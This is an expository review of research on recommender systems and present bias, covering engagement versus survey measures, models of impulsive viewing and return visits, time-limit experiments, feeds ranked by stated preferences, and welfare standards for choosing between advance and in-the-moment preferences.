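Surveys can also show how well a service's interpretation of its logs matches what users report. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey that asked a random sample of users how well the short video they had just seen matched their interests. Users confirmed only 48.3 percent of the matches that Meta's existing rules had identified. Meta then trained a small model on the answers, using the main system's predictions, such as those of clicks and viewing time, as inputs. This raised the figure to 63.2 percent.

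Kleinberg and colleagues suggest checking whether changes that raise engagement also raise survey scores. In Meta's test of the new model on more than 10 million users, total engagement rose by 5.2 percent, high survey ratings rose by 5.4 percent and low ones fell by 6.8 percent. This is good evidence that the extra engagement didn't come at the expense of stated interest, but weaker evidence about utility, because people can find a video interesting and still regret staying up to watch it.

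A service can also ask people how long they want to spend and compare their answers with its logs. In the model, the excess of actual over intended viewing is $p/(1-p)$. Someone who wants to watch 2 items but watches 6 has an excess of 4, which implies a $p$ of 0.8. This comparison measures moreishness more directly than a satisfaction survey does, but the service shouldn't try to reduce the excess to zero. People who never open the app also have no excess, and in the example where tempting videos were also better, users were best off with an excess of about 0.4 items.

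Return visits provide a third check, because the reflective self decides whether to come back. Kleinberg and colleagues illustrate this with users whose outside options differ, with $W$ spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. Here $q$ is 0.5 and $v$ rises from 1 towards 1.7 as $p$ rises from 0 to 1. Working through their formulas gives these results:

| Moreishness ($p$) | Session length among visitors | Share of users who visit | Items per user, including those who stay away |
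|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 100% | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 80% | 2.4 |
| 0.7 | 4.3 | 38% | 1.6 |
| 0.8 | 6.0 | 4% | 0.2 |

A report covering only visitors would show longer sessions in each successive row of the table. Total viewing also rises at first, even though a fifth of users have left by the second row. The share of users who visit is the earliest warning sign, so an A/B test should count everyone assigned to each version, including those who never open the app.

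Changes to the interface can also reveal moreishness. Kleinberg and colleagues treat a suggested break as an item that has no value, appeals to no impulse and leaves the person's interest unchanged. If breaks make up a fifth of the stream and $p$ is 0.8, the number of videos per session falls from 6 to about 3.4, and utility rises from 0 to 1.7. When $p$ is 0.1, viewing hardly changes and utility falls slightly, from 3.9 to 3.4, because the breaks waste time. A large drop in viewing after the service adds breaks therefore suggests that impulse was keeping people there. Conversely, if autoplay increases viewing of celebrity gossip far more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish.

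### What the model takes for granted

The model treats items as independent draws from the same pool, so the tenth video is as good on average as the first. Real services first show the items they expect users to like most. Later videos are then worse on average, and satisfaction may fall with session length even if nobody watches on impulse. A service could mistake this decline for moreishness unless it also showed a few users items in random order.

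The model also assumes that users have learned from experience what a visit is worth to them on average, though they don't have to know $p$ or $q$. In the terms used earlier, the reflective self is sophisticated. A naive user who ignored the impulsive self would expect a utility of 4 at every level of $p$. At a $p$ of 0.9 they would watch 11 items, end up with a utility of −5, and come back the next day expecting 4 again. The service can't tell from such users' return visits whether they are being harmed, so it has to rely on surveys.

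The model also assumes that people's tastes don't change, though Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that habits may be an important cause of overuse. A person with a habit may return because of past visits, whatever they expect from the next one.

Finally, the model's users don't try to influence what the service learns about them. Shirali studies users who do. The reflective self chooses whether to accept a recommendation, the impulsive self determines how long the user watches, and the service recommends whatever produces the most viewing. Suppose a person watches six episodes whenever they start an action series but only two when they start a documentary series, which they would rather see. If they always accept documentaries, the service gets more viewing by recommending documentaries only when they accept action series less than a third of the time.

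Users who refuse a recommendation give up some entertainment now for better recommendations later. Shirali proves that only users who plan far enough ahead find this worthwhile, and the rest end up with whatever suits the service. If users can send a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click on a button that does nothing else, they don't need to plan nearly as far ahead. The result is purely theoretical, but it suggests that a service should give a deliberate refusal more weight than a long session that followed a single click.

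### Separating lasting from fading reasons to return

Two groups of researchers have tried to estimate value directly instead of checking whether engagement is a good guide to it. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, use the timing of return visits. They assume that a session can bring a person back in two ways. The pull of moreish content fades quickly, while the effect of valuable content lasts. The rate at which a user visits at time $t$ is

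$$\lambda(t) = \mu + \sum_{i}\left(a_i k_1 e^{-k_1(t-t_i)} + b_i k_2 e^{-k_2(t-t_i)}\right)$$

Here $\mu$ is the rate at which the person would visit regardless of earlier visits, and the sum runs over earlier visits at times $t_i$. Visit $i$ directly prompts $a_i$ further visits through impulse and $b_i$ through value. The impulse effect fades at rate $k_1$, and the value effect fades more slowly, at rate $k_2$. Statisticians call this a Hawkes process and use similar formulas for earthquakes, which also trigger one another.

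Suppose one session of gossip videos has an $a$ of 0.4 and a $b$ of 0.1, and one session of documentaries has the reverse. Each session directly prompts half a visit on average. Agarwal and colleagues set $k_1$ to 4 and $k_2$ to 1 in their simulations. With these values and time measured in days, the gossip prompts 0.27 visits in the first six hours and the documentaries prompt 0.15. After the first day, the gossip prompts only 0.04 more visits, and the documentaries 0.15 more. Given enough visits, the method can infer from such timings which kinds of content have lasting effects, and the service can then rank items by those effects alone.

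The method needs the time of every visit, the items the person viewed and a numerical description of each item. It doesn't need ratings or viewing times. Agarwal and colleagues prove that enough data will reveal both effects, provided that they fade at different rates and that users see a wide enough variety of content. The content of a session also must not depend on when the person visited before. Personalized services have difficulty meeting that condition because they normally update their recommendations after each visit.

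Agarwal and colleagues tested the method only on artificial data they generated from the same formula. It recovered the true values well when the decay rates were far apart, but couldn't separate impulse from value when the rates were equal. One of the tests used 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions each for a single simulated user. A real person who opened an app ten times a day would need about 280 years to produce that many sessions. Agarwal and colleagues suggest pooling data from people who behave alike, which would help only if those people also value the same things.

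Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, found that the median time to a Pinterest user's next visit was about 2.7 hours shorter after sessions of more than 20 minutes than after briefer ones. They take this as a sign of lasting engagement, but in the Hawkes model a quick return could equally come from impulse. The comparison is also observational, and people who use Pinterest heavily probably have both longer sessions and shorter gaps between them.

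Wang and colleagues also tried to predict which people who had been active on at most one day a week would become active on at least three days a week for the next two weeks. About 4 percent did. When the researchers ranked each day's activity against the user's own history, more clicking seemed to predict more activity later. But people who see more items also click more. When the researchers divided clicks by the number of items seen and compared the result with the user's recent norm, a higher rate predicted less activity later. Light browsing across many topics showed the same reversal. Saving items and exploring related ones in depth predicted more activity under both methods.

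However, Wang and colleagues were predicting activity, not satisfaction. A moreish feed would also produce deep exploration, and Pinterest itself calls the chain of related items that people explore a "rabbit hole".

The length of the return window matters too. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues surveyed users of a large social media platform after individual videos and tested whether the answers helped predict who would return the next day. Their model was right 78 percent of the time without any survey, and 83 percent with answers about how likely people were to return for similar posts. Answers about whether the video had been worth their time didn't improve the model's accuracy at all, and answers about interests made no significant difference.

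Next-day return therefore seems a poor substitute for asking whether the time was well spent. One video may be too small a part of a day to affect the next day, but the question about returning also concerned one video, and it helped. In a two-week A/B test, a ranking based on that question increased sessions per user by 0.03 percent and reduced "not interested" reports by 2.6 percent. Bakhshi and colleagues say these results don't establish longer-term value to users.

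Some services wait longer. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes a system at Spotify that predicts on how many of the next 60 days a listener will return to a particular podcast, album or playlist. A long window gives fading impulses time to disappear. At the decay rates Agarwal and colleagues used in their Hawkes simulations, about 98 percent of the impulsive effect would be gone after a day, but they chose those rates for convenience and didn't measure them in real users.

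Even a 60-day window doesn't account for habit. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) notes that people may return out of habit, compulsion or a lack of alternatives. Agarwal and colleagues leave long-term addiction out of their model, so their method would count the lasting influence of addiction as value. This is a real danger, since nearly a quarter of the participants in Kirk and colleagues' month-long study came to want their AI companion more while liking it less.

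Survey answers and return visits sometimes agree. According to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), several platforms reported that at least one of their models for predicting survey answers about individual items correlated with long-term retention. Others didn't, and the result depended on the wording of the survey and the definition of retention. A service that wants to use return visits to measure value should first check that they agree with its own users' survey answers over the period it plans to use.

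### Separating enrichment from temptation

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, compare what people choose with how they rate it afterwards. Each item offers a user some enrichment $e$, meaning the value they get from it, and some temptation $\tau$, meaning its immediate appeal. Both affect choices and ratings, but in different proportions:

$$\text{choice score} = w_C\,e + (1-w_C)\,\tau \qquad\qquad \text{rating score} = w_R\,e + (1-w_R)\,\tau$$

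The method assumes that $w_R$ is larger than $w_C$, meaning that people think more about enrichment when they rate an item than when they choose it. With two scores and known weights, a developer can solve for both $e$ and $\tau$.

Suppose $w_C$ is 0.25 and $w_R$ is 0.75, which are typical values in the paper's simulations. If an action film has a choice score of 7 and a rating score of 5, its enrichment must be 4 and its temptation 8. If a documentary scores 3.5 and 6.5, its enrichment must be 8 and its temptation 2. Clicks favour the action film, while ratings favour the documentary by only 1.5 points, much less than the 4-point difference in enrichment.

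The service still shouldn't necessarily recommend the documentary, because what people gain from a recommendation depends on what they would otherwise choose. One of the researchers once ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, a film of nearly four hours, as their first DVD from Netflix and returned it unwatched four months later. They finally saw it on a 15-hour flight, when they had little else to do.

Suppose the alternative tonight is scrolling through gossip, with an enrichment of 1 and a temptation of 6, and so a choice score of 4.75. If the service recommends the documentary, the person scrolls instead and gets an enrichment of 1. If it recommends the action film, they watch it and get 4. A popular science programme with an enrichment of 6 and a temptation of 5 would score 5.25, so they would choose it over the gossip and get 6. But if the alternative is revising for an exam, with an enrichment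 of 9 and a temptation of 1, all three programmes would draw the person away from something better. The service should then recommend something dull or nothing at all. Anwar and colleagues prove that, with full information, the best policy is to recommend whichever item gives the highest expected enrichment in the current round, including the enrichment from the alternative if the person turns the item down.

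To estimate all this, a service has to record everything it offered and what people picked, including the times they left without picking anything. It also needs ratings and a short survey on how enriching people's alternatives are on average. Anwar and colleagues also assume that the choice scores of those alternatives follow a bell curve and are unrelated to how enriching the alternatives are. The second assumption looks doubtful, since enrichment is part of the choice score.

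They tested the method on 1,000 simulated users, and it gave them more enrichment than recommendations based on clicks, ratings, temptation or enrichment alone. They also used MovieLens, a public dataset of 32 million film ratings. It doesn't record which films people were offered, so the researchers reconstructed plausible offers from the dates of the ratings. They assumed that the ratings reflected enrichment only, estimated the remaining values and simulated what users would choose. The method again did best, but the simulation relied on the method's own assumptions. Apparently no one has published a trial of either this method or the Hawkes model on a live service.

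A service should first test the assumption about ratings. If people weigh enrichment and temptation the same way when they rate as when they choose, the two equations are identical and no amount of data can separate $e$ from $\tau$. This may be nearly the case when someone gives a thumbs-up in the middle of a binge. To test the assumption, the service could ask some users to rate a programme as it ends and others to rate it the next morning. If tempting programmes score lower the next morning while enriching ones score about the same, the immediate ratings probably reflect temptation strongly, and the service should use the later ones.

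## What happens when feeds follow considered preferences

A service can ask people what they want and rank its feed by their answers, rather than inferring what they value from their clicks. Researchers have tried this with tweets, news articles and short videos. In the largest experiment, people clicked on fewer recommendations but felt that their time was better spent.

Such answers are considered preferences, meaning what people say they want on reflection, but they aren't necessarily choices made ahead of time. Someone might pause halfway through a session to say which videos they would ideally watch, when the next video is only seconds away. Only one of the experiments below varied how far in advance people chose, and it concerned how long they spent on apps, not what the apps showed them.

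### How much use people choose a day ahead

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) tracked the phone use of 1,933 American adults from spring to summer 2020. At the start, they spent an average of 153 minutes a day on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

A random 60 percent of participants received a tool for setting a daily time limit on each app. Changes took effect the next day, so nobody could raise a limit mid-session. Most people could postpone a limit when they reached it, though some had to wait up to 20 minutes first. Setting limits was optional, but in the final weeks 78 percent still had limits below their earlier use. Over 12 weeks, people with the tool used the apps 22 minutes a day less than people without it, a 16 percent reduction.

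People had planned to cut their use by more than 22 minutes. The limits they set would have reduced their earlier use by 53 minutes a day if they had never postponed them. About half of the 22 minutes they saved went to other apps on the same phone, where they had set fewer limits.

A second treatment tested for habits. A random quarter of participants earned $2.50 for every hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. They used the apps 56 minutes a day less while the payments lasted, 19 minutes less in the following three weeks, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that.

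Allcott and colleagues combined the two results to estimate that self-control problems cause 31 percent of use. In the first three weeks, the limits reduced use by 24.3 minutes a day, and the main estimate assumes that they removed all temptation. The bonus results imply that each minute of steady daily use creates a habit worth another 0.49 minutes. Long-run use $x$ is therefore

$$x = x_0 + 0.49x$$

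where $x_0$ is what people would use without the habit. Lowering $x_0$ by 24.3 minutes lowers $x$ by 24.3/(1 − 0.49), or about 48 minutes, which is 31 percent of 153.

Half of that figure depends on habits weakening over time, which the experiment didn't show. The model predicts that the effect of the limits would grow, but it shrank slightly. Allcott and colleagues suggest that people may have lost some motivation to use the limits. The 16 percent reduction is better supported, although it may understate temptation because people could postpone their limits.

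The control group also predicted its own use for the next three weeks and underestimated it by only 6 minutes a day, or 4 percent. Reminders of their recent use and payments for accurate predictions probably helped. Most people seem to know roughly how much they will use these apps, even when they would prefer to use them less. If a service asks users "How long will you spend here tomorrow?", their answers will therefore be forecasts rather than considered preferences.

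These averages hide large differences between people. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a later policy paper, estimates that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. It also notes that short videos have become much more popular since 2020, and that the surveys guided people through setting limits to match their ideal use. Simply offering the tool would probably have had less effect.

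### Ranking by what people say they want

Time limits reduce how much of a feed people see without changing what is in it. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) examined feed contents in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. Over two weeks in February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each of 806 American users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and reported how each one made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

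Compared with the most recent tweets, the engagement-ranked ones expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility between political sides (0.24). They also left people feeling worse about their political opponents (0.17). Participants wanted the engagement-ranked political tweets less (0.18), but wanted the engagement-ranked tweets overall slightly more (0.06). The audit is therefore evidence against how the algorithm selects political tweets, but it doesn't show that people would prefer a chronological feed.

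In a long-running Twitter test described in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, people with a chronological feed saw about 38 percent fewer tweets a day. Engagement ranking evidently leads people to see far more tweets, though they want those tweets only slightly more.

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on stated preferences by keeping the ten tweets each person most wanted out of the 20 or so they had judged. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, and people felt happier reading it. But it was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. It had fewer attacks on the reader's own side but about as many on the other side.

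People may therefore want one-sided political content even on reflection. But a feed can reduce political hostility without overriding their answers. Participants could only answer "yes", "indifferent" or "no", so many tweets tied. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without political hostility, they greatly reduced hostility without showing people more tweets from their own side.

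A real feed would probably change less than the simulated one, because participants had already judged every tweet in the simulation, while a platform has to predict their answers. One platform at the workshop behind *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual survey answers. If both follow a bell curve, ranking the same tweets by such predictions would achieve only about a fifth of the simulation's gain in how much people want the tweets they see. A platform could recover some of the difference by choosing from thousands of tweets instead of 20.

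Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, tested predictions on articles that people hadn't yet seen. They first asked 898 people how much they would "actually" and "ideally" want to read each of 52 news articles, then trained a separate set of models on the answers to each question. In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants reacted to 42 of the articles, and one of the two systems then recommended one of the other ten to most of them. The results below come from the 2,504 people for whom the two systems picked different articles.

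| | Recommended for "actual" preference | Recommended for "ideal" preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it (7-point scale) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Felt better off after reading | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People could choose between the article the model predicted they ideally wanted and a random one from the same ten, and 60 percent preferred the random one. The researchers made everyone read the recommended article anyway, so the ratings include people who would have skipped it on a real service and gained nothing. The benefits were similar for people who had chosen the recommended article, but a real service would deliver them to fewer people.

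Neither experiment varied how far in advance people chose what to read. Milli and colleagues asked about tweets that people had just read. Khambatta and colleagues asked about one article in one sitting and changed only the wording of the question, from "actually" to "ideally". The second experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the question affects people's answers than that people would choose differently in advance.

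### Whether people just say what sounds good

The "ideal" system was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, and the "actual" system was more likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal. People may say they ideally want finance tips because that sounds respectable. Their later ratings don't rule this out, because "my time was well spent" also sounds better after an article about saving than after one about a scandal. Participants said they would pay 19 percent more for the "ideal" service, but they didn't have to pay.

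Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, tried to reduce this pressure by asking people to design a feed for someone else. They gave American social media users aged 18 to 24 one minute to scroll through eight posts and react as they normally would. Participants then divided 10 coins among eight other posts of the same types, according to what they wanted in an ideal feed. The researchers counted a gap if someone engaged with a low-quality type of post but gave that type no more than one coin.

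Of the 38 people who passed the other checks, 34 had a gap. This is less damning than it sounds, because an even split would give each post 1.25 coins, so someone who gives a post one coin hasn't rejected it. The two tasks also differed in time pressure and in the posts used, so the study combined a different question with more time for reflection. It did not vary lead time.

In interviews of about an hour each, twenty people with a gap then arranged up to 15 posts for a fictional activist, independent or young conservative. They favoured more trustworthy sources than a feed ranked by the posts' total engagement did, and their feeds resembled the engagement-ranked feed even less than random feeds did. They mixed left- and right-leaning sources about as evenly as the engagement-ranked feed, which seems to contradict the Twitter simulation. But the researchers had deliberately included posts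 from both sides, and people may think others should see opposing views without wanting to see more of those views themselves.

Four of the 20 produced something close to an engagement-ranked feed. Two did so on purpose because they were thinking like a company that wants to keep its users. The other two wanted a trustworthy, educational feed but didn't know which sources were reliable. Information about the sources might have helped them, but more time to reflect would not have.

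*Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) raises the related objection that people often know what they prefer but not why, so asking them to explain their preferences could produce reasons that have little to do with their choices. The paper recommends supplementing behavioural data with stated preferences, not replacing it.

The wording of a question can also affect how hard people try to sound respectable. Platform staff at the 2024 workshop said that "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" often get different answers. They also found "worth your time" too low a bar, because most people choose 4 or 5 out of 5. To separate excellent videos from good ones, YouTube has used a scale that runs from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding", with mostly positive options.

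Choices that require people to give something up are better evidence that they mean what they say. Participants in *Digital Addiction* let the limits interrupt them for 12 weeks, and were willing to give up an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. The researchers carried out these choices for a few randomly selected people, so participants had a reason to answer truthfully. By contrast, few of Augenblick and colleagues' participants would pay anything to be bound to their work plans. Phone users may value limits more because they face the temptation every day, or because most of them could postpone a limit when they needed to. Neither study shows whether people would pay for different content.

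### Keeping stated preferences up to date

Even an honest answer can become outdated. One participant in Kim and colleagues' study said that people might feel liberal on some days and "something else" on others. If a service relies on a settings page, users have to notice when their feed no longer suits them, remember the page and return to it.

Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, describe a browser extension for YouTube Shorts that asks for preferences while people scroll. Suppose someone wants more science facts and fewer video game clips:

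1. They create a "See More" preference for science facts. If they watch several game clips and then dislike one, Compass suggests an "Avoid" preference for games.
2. Compass compares upcoming videos with these preferences. When it is unsure whether a video counts as a science fact, it asks.
3. If fewer than 6 percent of the videos in the past 48 hours match the "See More" preference, Compass searches for suitable videos, then plays and likes them in a background tab. YouTube's algorithm treats this simulated engagement as the user's own.
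4. If that doesn't work quickly enough, Compass inserts science videos into the feed itself. It also removes game clips before the user sees them.

Fifteen people took part in a 10-day trial with up to five half-hour sessions. Eight used Compass, and the other seven used a version that let them state the same kinds of preferences on a separate page but required them to update those preferences and realign the feed themselves. Both groups stated preferences about videos they would see later, so the trial tested the effect of prompts and automatic updates to the preferences and feed, not the effect of stating preferences in advance. Neither group used an ordinary feed.

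With Compass, 49 percent of the videos matched a "See More" preference, compared with 20 percent in the other group. Compass users also felt more in control. They rated their time as better spent, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial was so small that it could reliably detect only differences of about one and a half standard deviations. The larger share of matching videos, some of which Compass had inserted, shows that Compass did what it was built to do, but not that people were better off.

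Compass users refined their preferences 11.5 times each on average, while the other group made one refinement in total. One person in that group forgot the system existed. The difference shows that people rarely correct a list they have to go and find. The counts don't measure how quickly preferences become outdated, because many refinements corrected errors in how Compass had interpreted a person's meaning.

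Simulated engagement also makes the logs harder to interpret. When someone plays science videos in a background tab without watching them, YouTube still records views. An analyst who didn't know this would mistake a stated preference for behaviour, and might conclude that the person's clicks and considered preferences agreed.

Large platforms have the same difficulty with controls. Most of the platforms at the workshop reported that at most a few percent of users use any ranking control other than following accounts. Similarly, only 5 percent of Allcott and colleagues' participants were already using an app to limit their phone use. Yet when participants were guided through setting limits in the surveys, 89 percent set limits below their earlier use at some point, so most people who don't use a control may never have considered it.

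Defaults have a similar effect. According to a 2021 Meta document, 0.72 percent of people hid like counts when they had to turn the setting on, but 35 percent left them hidden when that was the default. An unchanged setting is therefore poor evidence of what someone wants on reflection.

Controls can help even people who never use them. Facebook users rarely click the X that hides a post, but the company trained a model on these clicks to predict which posts people would dislike. Ranking with the model improved answers to the "worth your time" survey by 3.3 percent. However, the people who click may be unusual, and some hide or report posts to influence what others see. Surveys shown to random users avoid much of this problem if enough people answer.

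### What platforms lose, and for how long

A platform that follows considered preferences may lose clicks at first, as the fall from 52 to 40 percent in Khambatta and colleagues' experiment suggests. Most published experiments are too short to establish whether it also loses users. The longest relevant trials come from the platforms, and *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* describes two in which the early result later reversed.

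YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group. Facebook did roughly the opposite by removing some quality criteria from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, these users saw about 0.4 percent more posts. After two years, they were less active than other users.

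Platforms typically test a change for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. Based on a test that short, YouTube would probably have rejected its change and Facebook would have kept the weaker ranking.

But both companies used quality scores, which give a video or post the same score for every viewer. Considered preferences differ from person to person, and some people may sincerely want tabloid videos. Meta came closer to following considered preferences when it ranked Reels by each person's predicted survey answers, and engagement rose instead of falling. However, the survey asked about people's interests, not what they would choose on reflection. Platforms have private findings, but the workshop's participants knew of no clear public evidence that ranking by survey answers helps to keep users.

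If a change in content reduces use of a feed, that use may eventually recover, because people return to a feed they find worthwhile. Use may not recover when a service helps people spend less time on it. In the last week of the *Digital Addiction* experiment, people with the limit tool were still using the apps 19 minutes a day less than people without it, and they had chosen to use them less.

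## Deciding which moment's preference should count

A developer who wants every record in a dataset to reflect the same lead time has to choose that lead time first. With a lead time of a week, the streaming service's data would favour the documentary, and with a lead time of zero they would favour the action film. Better measurement can't settle the choice, because even a perfect estimate of every viewer's beta would only predict who will switch. The service would still have to decide which of a viewer's two choices to act on.

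Economists and philosophers have proposed several standards for such conflicts. The table applies four of them to the viewer with a beta of 0.5.

| Standard | Rule | Verdict on the two films |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run | Count enjoyment in every period without present bias | Documentary, 8 to 6 |
| In-the-moment | Follow the choice the person makes when the outcome is immediate | Action film, 6 to 5 |
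| Unambiguous choice | Rank one option above another only if the person never chooses the reverse | No ranking |
| Second-order | Follow the desire the person wants to act on | Depends on the viewer |

### Taking the long view

O'Donoghue and Rabin recommend judging people's choices by long-run utility, the value a person would give the options if they were all still in the future. In the beta-delta model, this means setting beta to 1, which favours the documentary.

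Earlier economists had wanted to take account of what the person prefers at every point in time. Part of O'Donoghue and Rabin's argument for long-run utility is that it frequently leads to the same conclusions as this approach, its main rival. They conjecture that long-run utility will come to be seen as the best single standard. But they concede that economists haven't agreed on one, and they advise researchers to check whether their conclusions hold under others. The verdict on the two films doesn't hold under the in-the-moment standard, which reverses it.

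Defenders of the long-run standard can also claim a majority, since the viewer prefers the documentary on every day before the viewing and the action film only on the evening itself. Bernheim and Rangel, in *Beyond revealed preference*, object that the result depends on what one counts, and that immediate choices may be the majority if one counts how often people face each kind of choice. Immediate choices would certainly be the majority in a streaming service's logs.

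Researchers who model conflicted users often side with the long-run self from the start. Kleinberg and colleagues, for example, give the impulsive self's enjoyment no value. That goes further than O'Donoghue and Rabin, whose standard counts all 6 units of the action film. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, use the term "privileged reward" for approaches that treat one set of a person's preferences as correct and judge everything by it. They see nothing wrong with this if it leads to good behaviour, but point out that the developer must make a value judgement about which preferences to privilege.

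### Asking the person on the sofa

The opposite view is that the person about to watch the film should decide, because they are the one who will experience it. They also know more about their mood and who they are with than they did when they made the plan. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge this argument too, noting that people may understand their needs best when those needs are immediate and concrete.

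The argument is strongest when the whole outcome falls within the evening. But three-quarters of the documentary's value comes later, and the viewer experiences that part too. If the viewer rated each part while living through it, the documentary would score 2 tonight and 6 later, for a total of 8 against the other option's 6. Following tonight's choice is therefore different from caring about how each moment feels.

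The better reason to follow tonight's choice is that the viewer knows more by tonight than they did earlier. This supports a short lead time, such as the two hours suggested for the homework test, but it doesn't necessarily support having no lead time.

### Acting only on choices that never conflict

Bernheim and Rangel try to avoid favoring either moment's preference. Under their standard, one option is better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. The viewer with a beta of 0.5 chooses each film on one occasion, so the standard doesn't rank them. A viewer with a beta of 0.8 picks the documentary both times, so the standard ranks it as better.

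In the hypothetical homework test, 200 students made choices for both a deferred and an immediate session, and 148 of them gave the same answer both times. Under this standard, the company could act on those students' answers, but it would have no guidance for the other 52, the students for whom it most needs guidance.

Researchers can sometimes resolve a conflict by disregarding one of the choices. Bernheim and Rangel allow this when a person has misunderstood the options, as when American visitors to Britain step into the road after looking only to the left. They have also argued that cues associated with an addictive drug disrupt the brain's forecasts of reward, so choices made in other conditions are a better guide to the person's preferences. A streaming service could use similar reasoning if autoplay started the action film before the viewer had seen the alternatives. But a viewer who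 looks at both films and picks the action film hasn't misunderstood anything. The service would need evidence of a malfunction comparable to the one caused by drug cues before disregarding that choice.

In later work, Bernheim continues to define welfare by what people choose. He argues that attempts to measure well-being directly, which would include measuring which film leaves people better off, run into serious conceptual difficulties.

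### What people want to want

A smoker may want a cigarette and wish they didn't want it. In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2026) follows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt in calling such a wish a second-order desire, and argues that acting on these desires is part of being one's authentic self. Feeds based on clicks frustrate second-order desires because behaviour doesn't reveal them. A twelve-second view of a video produces the same log entry whether the person watched because they like such videos, because it was eye-catching, because they hate it, or because their spouse started talking to them.

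This standard can favor either film. One viewer may wish they were the kind of person who watches documentaries, while another may be trying to work less and relax more, and wholeheartedly approve of watching an action film. The two could have the same beta and make the same choices at both lead times, so the service would have to ask them what they want to want. Brown suggests surveys, feeds curated by outside providers and recommenders that users can talk to.

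Some people have no preference until someone asks. In Brown's example, a lawyer's desire to be a painter forms only after a colleague asks whether she always saw herself as a lawyer. A service that asks "Would you like to watch more documentaries?" may likewise create the desire it records. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, conclude from research on surveys and framing that asking people for their preferences always helps form them.

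Following stated desires too closely could also prevent people from discovering new ones. Brown describes a BBC journalist, Ellie House, who realized she was bisexual after Netflix recommended more and more series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters, which she probably would not have asked for.

Bernheim and Rangel raise a deeper problem with letting people resolve their own conflicting choices. The viewer would have to decide before the evening of the film, so the decision would itself be an advance choice and couldn't impartially judge whether advance choices deserve more weight than immediate ones. Asking at several moments would at least show whether the viewer's answer depends on the timing.

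### Reasons to doubt advance choices

Developers can apply the long-run standard by trusting choices people make in advance, because beta then cancels out of the comparison. This works in the beta-delta model, but advance choices can be distorted in other ways.

Present bias can distort a choice made in advance when planning brings immediate pleasure. A viewer who adds a documentary to the watchlist gives up no entertainment that evening and may enjoy feeling cultured right away. Suppose that this feeling is worth 0.75 and that the documentary's later benefits are only 3. A week ahead, the documentary is worth 0.75 + 0.5 × (2 + 3) = 3.25 and the action film is worth 0.5 × 6 = 3, so the viewer lists the documentary. But without present bias, the documentary is worth only 5.75, even including the pleasure of planning to watch it, and the action film is worth 6.

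People also mispredict their future tastes. O'Donoghue and Rabin give the example of shoppers who keep buying snacks in small packets when a large one would be cheaper. These shoppers may keep underestimating how many snacks they will want, though an economist might conclude that they buy small packets to protect themselves from overeating. A watchlist full of documentaries could likewise reflect a deliberate plan or a repeated mistake about what the viewer will feel like watching.

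Hindsight doesn't always favour the virtuous choice either. Kivetz and Keinan (2006), in *Repenting Hyperopia*, found that people increasingly regret choosing virtue over pleasure as time passes. An earlier draft by Keinan and Kivetz describes a study in which 63 travellers and park visitors each recalled an occasion when they had to choose between work and pleasure. The researchers randomly assigned them to recall a recent or a distant choice, and to recall choosing one or the other. Participants then rated their current regret from 1 to 7:

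| | Choice made last week | Choice made at least five years ago |
|---|---|---|
| Chose work | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Chose pleasure | 2.2 | 1.4 |

People felt less guilt about pleasure when the choices were distant, but a stronger sense of having missed out. In the draft, 69 students showed a similar pattern. Those thinking about the previous week's winter break mostly wished they had worked, studied or saved more, while those thinking about the previous year's mostly wished they had enjoyed themselves more. Twenty-four alumni looking back 40 years were even more inclined to wish they had enjoyed themselves more.

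These results don't show that the work was a mistake. Different people described the recent and distant choices, and a missed party may be easier to remember after five years than whatever the work achieved. Even a regret of 3.4 is below the middle of the scale. Kivetz and Keinan also accept that longtime smokers and compulsive buyers are likely to regret indulging. But their findings count against the assumption that people always prefer the documentary when they take a longer view.

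Some people even plan ahead to indulge themselves. The draft describes earlier research in which consumers chose a luxury reward over cash of equal or greater value, so that they couldn't spend the money on necessities. They did this when the reward was some way off, but switched to the cash when it was imminent. For these people, adjusting all records to reflect choices made well in advance would favour pleasure.

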